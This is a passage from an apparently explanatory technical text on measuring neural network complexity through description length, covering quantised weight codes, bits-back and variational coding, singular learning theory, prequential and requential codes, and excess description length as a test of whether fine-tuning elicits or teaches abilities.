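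Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combined this with a random subspace and counted everything the receiver needs. For d numbers rounded to L allowed values, the length is at most

d × H + L × (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits,

with d × H and log₂ d rounded up. H is the average number of bits needed to say which value a weight has, the 16 bits state an allowed value, and the log₂ d bits state how common it is. With 1,000 numbers, seven allowed values and an H of 2, the total is 2,184 bits, compared with 32,000 at full precision.

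Rounding a network's weights after training makes it less accurate, so Lotfi and colleagues kept training with the rounding in place and adjusted the allowed values along with the weights. They tried many settings of d and L. A larger d lowers the training error but lengthens the code, and stating which setting they chose adds only a few bits. Their best network for MNIST took 0.38 kilobytes. The previous record, 6.23 kilobytes, came from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which turned the length of a pruned and quantised network into a limit on its error. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the size fell from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes. These sizes gave the best guarantee on new data, and a network tuned for accuracy alone would be larger.

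For large language models, the usual choice is to quantise the weights after training. Qiu and colleagues report that the best methods reach four bits per weight or fewer with a minor drop in performance. Whether that drop is worth accepting depends on how much data there is. For a model with 100 million weights and two billion training tokens, going from 16 bits per weight to four saves 1.2 billion bits, or 0.6 bits per token, so the total description length falls if the loss rises by less than that. Going from four bits to three saves only another 0.05 bits per token. With ten times as many tokens, both savings per token would be ten times smaller, and the best precision would be higher.

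### Sending each weight only as precisely as it needs

Encoding every weight in a network at the same precision wastes bits on weights that hardly affect the output. Hinton and van Camp (1993) addressed this problem in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They first showed that if the sender rounds all weights to the same fine grid and encodes them with a fixed bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits grows with the sum of the squared weights. Minimising the total description length is then the same as ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights that people already used against overfitting. They called this a crude form of MDL because it accounts for the size of each weight but not the precision it needs.

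In their own code, known as the variational code, each weight is a bell curve Q with its own mean and width. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on another bell curve P, the prior. The total description length is

KL(Q ‖ P) + the average of L(D | w) over weights w drawn from Q,

where KL(Q ‖ P) is the KL divergence of Q from the prior, added up over all the weights.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a weight has mean 0.5. If the weight's standard deviation is 0.1, it takes 2.8 bits to encode. If the weight has to be ten times more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 6.1 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep the prior's mean and standard deviation, and takes no bits. Wider distributions take fewer bits to send but make the predictions noisier, which lengthens the code for the data. Training therefore adjusts the mean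 and standard deviation of every weight to make the combined code for weights and data as short as it can.

Hinton and van Camp tested the variational code on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each. They trained a network with 521 weights on 105 cases. They scored it by its squared error relative to always guessing the average, so a score of 1 is no better than that guess. On new molecules, the network scored 0.967 without any penalty on the weights and 0.286 with the variational code. Carefully tuned weight decay did a little worse than the code, at 0.317.

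But a different network from the one that scored 0.286 had the shortest total description Hinton and van Camp found. Its weights, apart from the bias on its output, were all equal and negative. It ignored the molecule and predicted the average, for a score of about 1. Training reached this solution whenever the full description length of the weights counted from the start. Hinton and van Camp avoided it by counting a twentieth of that length at first and raising the fraction in steps. They call the result a "serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. The second explanation seems likelier, since independent bell curves are an inefficient code for weights that work together, though 105 cases may also be too few to justify the description length of any useful network of this kind.

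Alex Graves extended the method to most kinds of network in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011). But on the image classifiers Blier and Ollivier tested, his version gave much longer codes than the method described in the next section.

### Getting the random bits back

Bits-back coding makes it possible to send a weight with a net message length of KL(Q ‖ P) bits, even though the receiver needs an actual number to run the network, and a number drawn from Q and written to many decimal places takes many bits. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the method to a 1990 paper by Chris Wallace, the co-inventor of minimum message length. Hinton and van Camp named it.

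Suppose a model has a single weight with 16 allowed values, all equally likely under the prior, and four of them fit the data equally well. Naming one value takes four bits. The sender has to pick one of the four good values, and it doesn't matter which. So the sender takes two bits from some other message waiting to go out, say 10, and uses them to pick the third good value. The receiver then does the following:

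1. decodes the weight, which took four bits;
2. decodes the data with the help of the weight;
3. runs the sender's learning algorithm on the data and finds the same four good values;
4. sees that the sender chose the third and reads off 10.

The sender transmits four bits for the weight, but two of them carry part of the other message. The weight's net description length is therefore two bits, which equals the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over four values and a uniform distribution over 16.

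A finer grid makes no difference. With 1,024 allowed values, 256 of them good, naming one takes ten bits and the choice carries eight bits of the other message, so the net cost is again two. This is why the variational code needs no decision about how many decimal places to send. (If the sender has no other message waiting, the refund is worthless, but the two bits are still a fair measure of what the data determine about the weight.)

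Honkela and Valpola also show that the best Q is the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits the data. With this Q, the total equals the length of the Bayesian mixture code from the previous section. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a real network, and any substitute lengthens the code by the KL divergence between the substitute and the posterior. A long variational code may therefore reflect a poor substitute rather than a complex network.

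### Why half of log n per parameter is too much

The classical penalty of (k/2) log₂ n assumes that different parameter settings give different distributions. Neural networks often violate this assumption. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output, so there is no need to use bits to encode them.

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models of this kind. It centres on the volume of weight space where the loss is within a tolerance ε of its minimum. If a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b², the settings within this tolerance form a disc. Dividing ε by four also divides the disc's area by four, so specifying a setting inside it takes two more bits. If the excess loss is only a², b has no effect and the settings form a strip.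 Dividing ε by four then only halves the area, so specifying a setting takes one more bit.

In general the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. An ordinary model with k parameters has λ = k/2, which recovers the classical penalty, and redundancy makes λ smaller. The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured around one set of trained weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a large value means small changes to the weights are likely to raise the loss, while a small value means many nearby settings work about as well.

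### The singular version of MDL

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a two-part code for such models. The sender and receiver choose a finite set of distributions such that every distribution the network can represent is close to one of them. They give each member of the set a probability proportional to the volume of weight settings that produce something close to it. Distributions that many weight settings produce therefore get shorter codewords than those that need finely tuned weights. Unlike NML, this code favours some distributions over others, and the network's architecture determines which.

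The sender still has to decide how close is close enough. With n examples, the data cannot distinguish distributions whose KL divergence is much below 1/n, so Urdshals and colleagues let the tolerance shrink at that rate. Substituting it into the volume formula gives the number of bits the code uses beyond the true distribution's own code length:

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded as n grows,

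where m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes only a small correction.

The formula implies that the best solution inside a single network can change with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a λ of 100, and another has a λ of 200 but a loss that is 0.001 bits per example lower. The simpler solution gives the shorter total up to about 2.1 million examples, and the more complex one gives the shorter total after that. This is the same tradeoff as between the first-order and second-order Markov chains, except that here both candidates have the same number of parameters.

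The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source the network can represent exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each block of text that fills the model's context window as one example.

### How well it tracked compressibility

They then checked the theory against the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and checkpoints saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that point. This is a generous tolerance, equal to 0.72 bits per token if the loss is in the usual natural-log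 units.

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient of a large network, so it has to be estimated. The procedure moves the weights at random near their trained values, while pulling them back towards those values, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise means a larger coefficient. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a high-end GPU.

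The two measurements rose together. For each model there was a range of checkpoints over which a straight line related the coefficient to the critical number of levels, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The other ways of damaging the network gave weaker results:

- Low-rank factorisation mostly agreed, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relation went flat late in training.
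- Random noise in proportion to each weight agreed broadly, while noise of a fixed size gave a muddled picture.
- Removing attention heads at random gave curves so rugged that Urdshals and colleagues did not compare them with the coefficient at all.

The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the fits leave out some checkpoints and both quantities rise steadily during training. Plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives much the same curve, and almost any quantity that grows with training would correlate well. The paper also describes the straight line inconsistently, in one place as relating the coefficient to the number of levels and in another as relating it to bits, which are the logarithm of that number. The theory predicts a straight line in bits.

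A bigger problem is that the estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves list as unrealistic. With a coefficient of 500 and a billion examples, the leading term would be about 15,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes for a language model. The estimates also change with the settings of the procedure, so the team compares them only within one model during training. The coefficient is therefore a reasonable gauge of whether a given model is becoming more complex, but it cannot yet show which of two different models is simpler.

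### The parameter count stays in the answer

In practice, the length of a code built from a network's finished weights depends mostly on how many weights there are. Qiu and colleagues note that even a network trained on only a few examples typically has weights that are neither sparse nor low-rank. Rounding the weights too far changes the network's output, and quantisation can't go below one bit per weight anyway, so a billion weights take at least 125 megabytes.

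Qiu and colleagues also trained the same model on five billion tokens each of random strings, trivially repeating strings, images and text. Quantising the weights to between one and four bits gives the same range of sizes for all four trained models, although a model can learn a great deal from text and almost nothing from random strings.

The random subspace method partly avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 24, and the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. But they accepted a tenth less accuracy, and on ImageNet they could establish only that the dimension exceeded 500,000, for a network with 1.25 million weights. Lotfi and colleagues used a much better code, but it still gave shorter descriptions to networks with fewer parameters, even though larger networks tend to generalise better. They thought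 their compression was unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit, and suggested that a nonlinear scheme might show the larger networks to be simpler.

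## Measuring description length from the training run

Codes for a network's weights mostly measure how many weights there are. In the prequential code, the sender transmits the data in batches, without the weights, and encodes each batch with a network trained on the earlier batches. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the approach in 1984, and "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".

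### Encode a batch, then train on it

Suppose the sender and the receiver both have the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training program with all its settings, and the random seed. If the task is to label photographs, both also have the photographs. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender encodes the first batch of labels with the untrained network, or with equal probabilities for all classes.
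2. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their own copies of the network on it. They run the same program with the same seed, so the copies stay identical.
3. The sender encodes the second batch with the partly trained network, the receiver decodes it, and both train again.
4. They repeat this until the data run out.

The receiver ends up with all the labels and the same trained network as the sender. Computing the length of the message does not require sending it. The code length of each batch is the network's loss on that batch just before training on it, so the total is the area under the loss curve, measured on data the network has not yet trained on.

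For example, take 4,000 yes-or-no labels in four batches of 1,000. If the loss on the successive batches is 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 bits per label, the message takes 1,000 + 600 + 400 + 300 = 2,300 bits, compared with 4,000 for writing out the labels.

Laplace's rule of succession predicts each coin toss from the tosses so far. It is a prequential code in which training consists of updating a count. In a language model, the next token is the label, so the code covers the whole text. If training makes only one pass over the text, the ordinary training log already contains the code length.

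### The labels of 50,000 photographs

Blier and Ollivier were the first to show how short this code can be for deep networks. They encoded the first ten CIFAR-10 labels by giving every class equal probability. They encoded the rest with several networks, training from scratch at 10 decoded labels and again each time that number doubled, up to 40,960.

The best prequential code took 45.3 kilobits, compared with 89.0 for the best variational code and 166 for a code giving every label equal probability. It used a network with 13 convolutional layers that labelled 93.3% of the test photographs correctly. The variational network was far less accurate, though the paper gives its accuracy as both 66.5% and 61.6%. On MNIST digits, the prequential code took 4.1 kilobits, compared with more than 22 for the variational code and 199 for equal probabilities.

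The 45.3 kilobits include everything the receiver needs to rebuild the network, whereas the compressed weights of a comparably accurate network took 14 million bits. Classical theory predicts no such gap, because under its assumptions the two-part, mixture and prequential codes all use about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code did so badly. They suggested that its Gaussian distributions may approximate the exact posterior poorly, or that even the exact mixture code may be long.

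The same 13-layer architecture gave a longer code when trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the photographs) and batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network).

Random labels are a useful check on description length because large networks can learn to reproduce them perfectly. Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on MNIST, first with the true labels and then with random ones, and measured the length of the variational code. With the true labels, the code became much shorter than one that gives every class equal probability, and half of its length was information in the weights. With random labels, it settled at the same length as the equal-probability code, and the weights held no information.

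No other code could have done noticeably better, since random labels are as hard to compress as coin tosses. In a prequential code, the labels already received don't help predict the next one.

Part of the 45.3 kilobits comes from the network's poor early predictions. A large network trained on a few hundred photographs overfits them, and its confident mistakes make the labels take more bits to encode than if every class were given equal probability. On CIFAR-10, the best network's loss per label fell below that of equal probabilities after about 1,000 photographs, but its running total took about 5,000 to do the same.

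The remedy is to encode each block with whichever of several models does best on it, and to tell the receiver which one. Identifying the model adds very few bits, and the method cut the total to 34.6 kilobits. Switching between copies of one network trained for different lengths of time did almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits. Almost a quarter of the original code length was therefore due to bad early predictions, which have little to do with the final network's complexity.

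### Separating the model from the data

The prequential code length covers the data and the network together. To compare how complex two networks are, one has to subtract the part that belongs to the data. There are two main ways to do this, for n training examples and losses in bits:

- **Prequential regret** = prequential code length − n × the final network's loss on the training data.
- **Excess description length** = prequential code length − n × the final network's loss on new data.

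Blier and Ollivier suggested reading the first difference as the information the weights hold about the data, and Yang and colleagues formally defined it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second difference.

Suppose the network in the four-batch example finishes with a loss of 0.10 bits per label on its training data and 0.25 on new data. Its regret is 2,300 − 400 = 1,900 bits, and its excess description length is 2,300 − 1,000 = 1,300 bits. The difference between the two is always n times the generalisation gap, which here is 600 bits. So if regret tracks the gap in experiments, that is partly because regret includes n times the gap by definition.

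Regret and excess description length diverge most when a network memorises. A network training on 1,000 random binary labels cannot predict a label it hasn't seen, so if it gives even odds to each, the prequential code takes 1,000 bits. If it then trains until it reproduces every label with certainty, its training loss is zero and its regret is 1,000 bits. No network can average less than one bit each on new labels, so the excess description length is at best zero. If memorising has left the network 90% confident in every answer, its loss on new labels is an average of 1.74 bits each, and the excess description length is about −740 bits.

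Both results are correct. The weights hold 1,000 bits, which are the labels themselves, and none of those bits helps with new data. Regret is therefore the better measure of the trained network's complexity, and excess description length is the better measure of how much it has learned about the source.

Yang and colleagues proved a result that supports treating the regret as a description of the weights, even though every bit in the message encodes a label. For the same inputs, the source could have produced many sets of labels, and training on each would produce a network. A code that gives the likelier networks shorter codewords can identify the one that training actually produced. If training is deterministic, the average length of its codeword is at most the average regret.

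The proof requires the final network to give its training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knew the source and the training program could give them by inferring them from the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network, and it fails when a network fits its data badly. In three of Yang and colleagues' 99 runs on CIFAR-100, the networks got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right and the regret was negative, which a description length cannot be.

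The result is only an upper limit on the description length, because the regret also includes every bit lost to predictions worse than the source allowed. A network that learns slowly therefore has a large regret even if it ends up simple.

Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach on new data, but that loss is rarely known. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the level at which the loss flattens out as the baseline. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls the area above the final loss a simple heuristic.

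One can calculate a real network's excess description length from published results. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports shortening the prequential code for the CIFAR-10 labels to about 31.9 kilobits. The final network had a loss of 0.35 bits per label on the test photographs, so 50,000 new labels would take about 17.3 kilobits. The difference of 14.6 kilobits, less than two kilobytes, is the excess description length, which covers what the network learned about photographs and their labels.

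For a language model, the subtraction involves much larger numbers. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens once, with an average loss of 3.4 bits per token, and finishes with an average loss of 3.1 bits per token on new text. The code takes 3.4 billion bits, and the excess description length is 0.3 billion bits, or 37.5 megabytes. An error of 0.01 bits in either average changes that result by 10 million bits. The prequential code, described in the next section, avoids the subtraction.

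### When the excess description length is positive

The excess description length is not negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step, on average, raises the loss on new data.

The reason is that each training example is new to the network when the network first meets it. Its expected code length is therefore the loss that the network, at that stage, would have on any new example. The whole message has the expected length

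L₀ + L₁ + … + Lₙ₋₁,

where Lᵢ is the loss on new data after training on i examples. Subtracting n times the final loss leaves the sum of the differences between each Lᵢ and the final loss. If training never makes the loss on new data worse, none of these differences is negative.

The excess description length per example is therefore the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss on new data. It doesn't measure the total improvement, and this distinction matters when judging the effects of fine-tuning.

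Donoway and colleagues list large learning rates, memorisation and training well past the best stopping point as ways to break the second condition. They also state that random labels give an expected value of exactly zero, but this assumes that the network's predictions stay close to even odds. The overconfident memoriser above breaks the condition, and its value is far below zero.

A single run can also give a slightly negative value by chance. The random variation in the total grows roughly with the square root of n, so the value per example becomes more reliable as n grows. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting the variation between runs, especially for small datasets.

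### Choices that change the answer

The prequential code length depends on the whole training run. A learning rate that is too low makes early predictions worse and lengthens the code, even if the final network is the same. Anyone who compares two networks therefore has to tune the training of both for a short code, or the worse-tuned network will look more complex.

Bornschein and colleagues measured such effects on CIFAR-10, where their baseline had a description length of 46.7 kilobits. Adjusting the network's confidence after each batch, softening the training labels slightly, and standardising the weights in each layer together reduced this to 33.6 kilobits. Standardising the weights saved the most.

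Retraining the network after every example gives the shortest code but takes too much computation, so people retrain once per block of examples. The later examples in a block are then encoded with an out-of-date network. Suppose the loss after i examples exceeds its final value by c/i bits. Encoding n examples one at a time then takes about c ln n more bits than encoding them all at the final loss. Retraining only when the data have doubled takes c extra bits per block, or c log₂ n in total, which makes the excess 44% larger. Yang and colleagues used up to 40 blocks, each adding about 15% to the data received so far. Under the same assumption, their excess would be only 7% larger than with one-at-a-time encoding.

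Blier and Ollivier retrained the network from random weights for each block. Yang and colleagues carried the weights over between blocks, which saves compute but can leave the network predicting slightly worse than one trained from scratch on the same data. Bornschein and colleagues trained continuously on small batches and kept mixing in earlier examples. This gave the shortest codes for most amounts of compute, but retraining from scratch gave shorter ones on CIFAR-100 with the largest amounts.

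**Data order.** Shuffling independent examples changes the code length of a single run but not the average over many runs, so models being compared should receive the data in the same order. For other data, such as text, the order itself matters. Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn better from English text in its normal order than in reverse, although the total Shannon information is the same both ways.

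Bornschein and colleagues also encoded the locations of 37 million photographs in the order in which people took them. Replaying mostly recent photographs during training gave the shortest codes, because the kinds of photograph changed over time. For shuffled image collections, it was best to replay all earlier examples about equally often.

**Several epochs.** Only the first encounter with each example counts towards the code, because the receiver already has the data and can repeat the later passes without help. But extra passes do change the final network, and with it both subtractions. The table continues the example of the 4,000 labels, whose prequential code stays at 2,300 bits throughout:

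| Training | Loss on training data | Loss on new data | Regret, bits | Excess description length, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Several passes | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| Far too many passes | 0 | 0.60 | 2,300 | −100 |

The regret keeps rising as the network fits its training data more closely. The excess description length rises while extra passes over the training data improve predictions on new data, and falls once they make those predictions worse.

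If a collection holds several copies of each photograph, a network that only memorises will do very well on a randomly chosen test set. Bornschein and colleagues note that the prequential code avoids this problem, because the network has to predict each photograph's label the first time it appears. The excess description length is more vulnerable because it uses a test set. Copies shared between the training and test data lower the final loss and make memorisation look like learning.

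A network looks simple under this code if it predicts well after seeing only a little data. Bornschein and colleagues showed this with images that each combined a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit, with the red digit always determining the label. They trained networks that saw only the red digit, the red and green digits, or all three. After 100,000 examples, no network was clearly better on held-out data. But the red-only network's code was about 430 bits shorter, and most of this gap arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

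Networks with fewer parameters do not necessarily get shorter codes. On ImageNet, a network with 101 layers predicted better than shallower ones from the start of the sequence, and on CIFAR-100, making a network narrower worsened its predictions throughout.

### Starting from a pretrained model

If the sender and receiver start with a pretrained model, the prequential code measures only the bits that the new data add. Two models with different pretraining can therefore give the same data very different code lengths, and a short code may mean only that a model's pretraining covered the subject.

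Donoway and colleagues use excess description length to ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or elicits one it already had. The distinction matters for safety because someone with very little data could elicit a dangerous ability that a model already has. Accuracy before and after fine-tuning may not reveal the difference. Suppose the loss of two models drops all at once from one bit per answer to zero, after 5 examples for one model and after 5,000 for the other. Their excess description lengths are then 5 bits and 5,000 bits.

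A large improvement that took few bits is the sign that training elicited an ability the model already had. A small excess description length alone is not enough to show this, since a model that learns nothing also scores zero.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain how this can happen. In one, a learner is choosing among many possible rules, and a single example settles which is right. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so if that is the answer, encoding it takes 10 bits and identifies the rule. The paper limits the contribution of one example to the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which would be one bit here. That limit holds on average, but an unlikely answer can take many more bits. A pretrained model may be in a similar position if it can already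 do a task in several ways and training only has to identify the right one.

Another toy model describes teaching. A task consists of 1,000 separate facts, each example tests one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves one bit whenever it comes up. The formula that Donoway and colleagues derive gives these values:

| Training examples | Excess description length, bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|
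| 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.26 |
| 1,790 | 534 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

After 100 examples the model has needed about 95 extra bits to encode facts that were new to it, but it would still need about 90 extra bits for 100 new examples. Only the difference, about 5 bits, counts as learning. With more examples, this difference rises towards a total of one bit per fact. Divided by the number of examples, it rises to a peak at about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls. Donoway and colleagues treat an initial rise in this per-example value as the sign of teaching, while in elicitation the value falls from the start.

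This pattern can be less clear in real tasks. If a model has to answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 12", it learns the form quickly, and those early gains can hide the slower growth of the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer. Rare abilities, even very important ones, are also hard to detect unless the test data concentrate on them, because a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs saves an average of only 0.01 bits per example.

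The experiments agree with the toy models. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to recover much of a model's best performance. The experiments cover several model families and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning.

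The most convincing evidence is an intervention that Donoway and colleagues describe. When models were first trained on a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, a task that previously had to be taught could be elicited instead, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This suggests that the pattern depends on what the model already knows, not just on how hard the task is.

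Limiting the number of weights that can change gives a separate check. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, so the pretrained model must already have contained the rest of what it needed for that improvement.

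## Compressing a model with training data it generates itself

Many of the bits in a prequential message have nothing to do with what the network learned. Qiu and colleagues show that the message's average length is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence between the true source and the network at each stage, summed over all the batches. The entropy is the number of bits that even a perfect predictor needs to record which examples were drawn.

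A binary source that produces ones 90% of the time, with each symbol independent of the rest, has an entropy of 0.469 bits per symbol. Encoding a million symbols therefore takes about 469,000 bits, although a single probability describes the source completely. The bits needed beyond the entropy are also used inefficiently. Encoding a batch takes extra bits for everything the network hasn't learned yet, but training on that batch closes only a little of the gap. While a language model is still learning common words, every chess move and chemical formula takes extra bits to encode, long before the model can learn anything from them.

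Regret and excess description length subtract the data's share afterwards, but Finzi and colleagues explain why the remainder isn't a code for the network. The message has no separate part from which a receiver could rebuild the network alone. Both lengths in the subtraction are also only upper limits, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit on anything. (The limit that Yang and colleagues proved for the average regret holds only under an extra condition.)

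Requential coding produces an actual code for the network. Finzi and colleagues outlined the method, and Qiu and colleagues described it in full in July 2026. The exact training examples matter little, because another random batch from the same source would work about as well, so the message only needs to let the receiver produce some batch of the right kind.

### Sending any suitable sample

Relative entropy coding makes this possible. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) explains it with the example of two people who own the same edition of a book. One can send the other a word by sending only how far along the book each letter next appears. In relative entropy coding, a random number generator replaces the book. The sender and receiver run it from the same seed, so both have the same endless list of proposals, and the sender transmits the position of one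 of them.

The proposals come from a distribution that both sides know, while the sender's choice has to follow a target distribution that only the sender knows. Suppose the shared distribution gives zeros and ones equal probability, and the target gives ones a probability of 0.9. If the sender draws a symbol from the target and encodes it with the shared distribution, it takes 1 bit. But 0.469 of that bit records which symbol the draw happened to give, and another draw would have served just as well. The rest is the KL divergence:

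0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

*Compressing Images by Encoding Their Latent Representations with Relative Entropy Coding (2020)* calls it counter-intuitive that sending a random sample can take far fewer bits than sending any specific one. In the extreme case, where the target and the shared distribution are the same, the receiver can take the first proposal on the list.

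Only long messages get close to 0.531 bits per symbol. The simplest way to choose a proposal is rejection sampling. The sender goes down the list, accepting every 1 and accepting each 0 with probability 1/9, so the accepted symbol is a 1 90% of the time. It is usually first or second in the list, but encoding its position takes 1.78 bits on average, which is more than sending the symbol itself.

If each proposal is a string of 1,000 symbols, the KL divergence is 531 bits, while a specific string drawn from the target takes 1,000. Rejection sampling would take about 848 bits, because it often rejects a good proposal and then accepts an equally good one much further down the list. Cheuk Ting Li and Abbas El Gamal studied a better rule in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017). It gives each proposal a random waiting time that increases down the list,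 divides that time by the ratio of the proposal's probability under the target to its probability under the shared distribution, and picks the proposal with the smallest result. An early proposal is therefore picked unless a later one has a much higher ratio.

Qiu and colleagues combine this rule with a standard code for whole numbers and prove that the average length is at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

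or 554 bits for the string of 1,000 symbols. Some overhead is unavoidable. Theis and Yosri (2021), in *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples*, note that for some distributions every method needs roughly log₂(1 + KL) extra bits. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) proves that the waiting-time rule comes within a constant number of bits of the best possible code. The proof also covers proposals from any distribution that can produce everything the target can. This matters here because in requential coding the proposals come from a half-trained network.

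Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, had already applied a similar method to a network's weights. They trained a distribution Q over the weights, with a bell curve for each weight, as in the variational code. They then drew full sets of weights from the shared prior P and sent the index of one that resembled a draw from Q. This takes about KL(Q ‖ P) bits for the weights alone, whereas bits-back coding reaches that length only if the receiver also gets the training data. The number of sets to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so the method can't encode a practical network in one piece.

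### The student and the teacher

Requential coding applies relative entropy coding to the training data instead of the weights. The network that the code describes is called the student. The teacher is a stronger model that only the sender has, usually a copy of the student that trains on real data. The sender and the receiver share the student's starting weights, the training program, the batch size and a random seed, and then proceed as follows:

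1. The student generates a list of proposals from the shared seed, each of them a whole batch of training data.
2. The sender picks one with the waiting-time rule, using the teacher's distribution as the target, and sends its position.
3. The receiver regenerates that batch directly from its position, without generating the earlier proposals.
4. Both train their copies of the student on the batch, so the copies stay identical, and they start again with the next batch.

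The receiver never has access to the teacher or any real data. Each message takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher and the student over the whole batch, so it is short when the two models' distributions are close.

For example, suppose the real source gives ones a probability of 0.9. The student starts at 0.5, and each batch of 1,000 symbols raises its probability by 0.1. The table compares the prequential code with requential codes for two teachers, one that matches the source from the start and one that stays 0.1 ahead of the student:

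| Batch | Student's probability of a one | Prequential code, bits | Requential, teacher at 0.9, bits | Requential, teacher 0.1 ahead, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 531 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 795 | 326 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 637 | 168 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 522 | 53 | 53 |
| Total | | 2,954 | 1,078 | 150 |

The entropy of the data accounts for 1,876 bits of the prequential total, and both requential codes avoid it. The code whose teacher stays just ahead of the student also avoids most of the remaining bits, because the student could only have moved 0.1 per batch.

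The table leaves out the overhead of each message, which would add at most 63 bits to the last column. That is a lot for such a small example but very little for a real network. If a batch has 524,288 tokens and the KL divergence is 0.05 bits per token, the divergence totals about 26,200 bits and the overhead is at most 35 bits.

The prequential code length is the area under a model's loss curve. Finzi and colleagues describe the requential length as approximately the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves on real data. The approximation is good when the teacher closely matches the source of the real data.

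### Keeping the teacher close

The teacher is useful only if it is ahead of the student, but the code gets longer as the two diverge. Qiu and colleagues give both networks the same architecture, starting weights and training settings, so the divergence starts at zero. They use two techniques to keep it small.

The first, teacher smoothing, reduces noise from the teacher's weights, which fluctuate from one training step to the next. The student would need bits to follow each fluctuation, so the sender generates the student's data from a running average of the teacher's recent weights. The average covers roughly the most recent 1% of training, and at least 50 steps, because a shorter average early in training led to very large divergences.

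The second, iso-loss projection, deals with drift between the teacher and the student. Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, and matching those differences takes bits without improving the student. At steps 100, 150, 225 and so on, each 1.5 times the last, the sender resets the teacher to a copy of the student. The teacher then trains on real data until it regains its earlier loss, while the student stays unchanged and the sender transmits nothing. The new teacher is as good as the old one and usually closer to the student. Each reset uses more real data and computation but doesn't add to the code length.

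### Measuring the length without running the encoder

A researcher can find the length of the code without searching for the accepted proposals, because the batch that the sender accepts has the same distribution as a batch drawn directly from the teacher. The researcher draws a batch from the teacher, compares the probabilities that the two networks give it, trains the student on it, and adds up the divergences. Qiu and colleagues put this at about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, or 1.33 times if the teacher's checkpoints already exist. Finzi and colleagues found it typically 2 to 10 times slower in practice, because the teacher has to generate all the data.

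The length of an actual message would vary around this average. For a network with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues estimate that the variation stays below 1% with 99% probability. Their proof assumes that the sender can search an unlimited list of proposals, so it shows that a code of this length exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Knowing that such a code exists is enough to measure complexity and to derive the error bounds in a later section.

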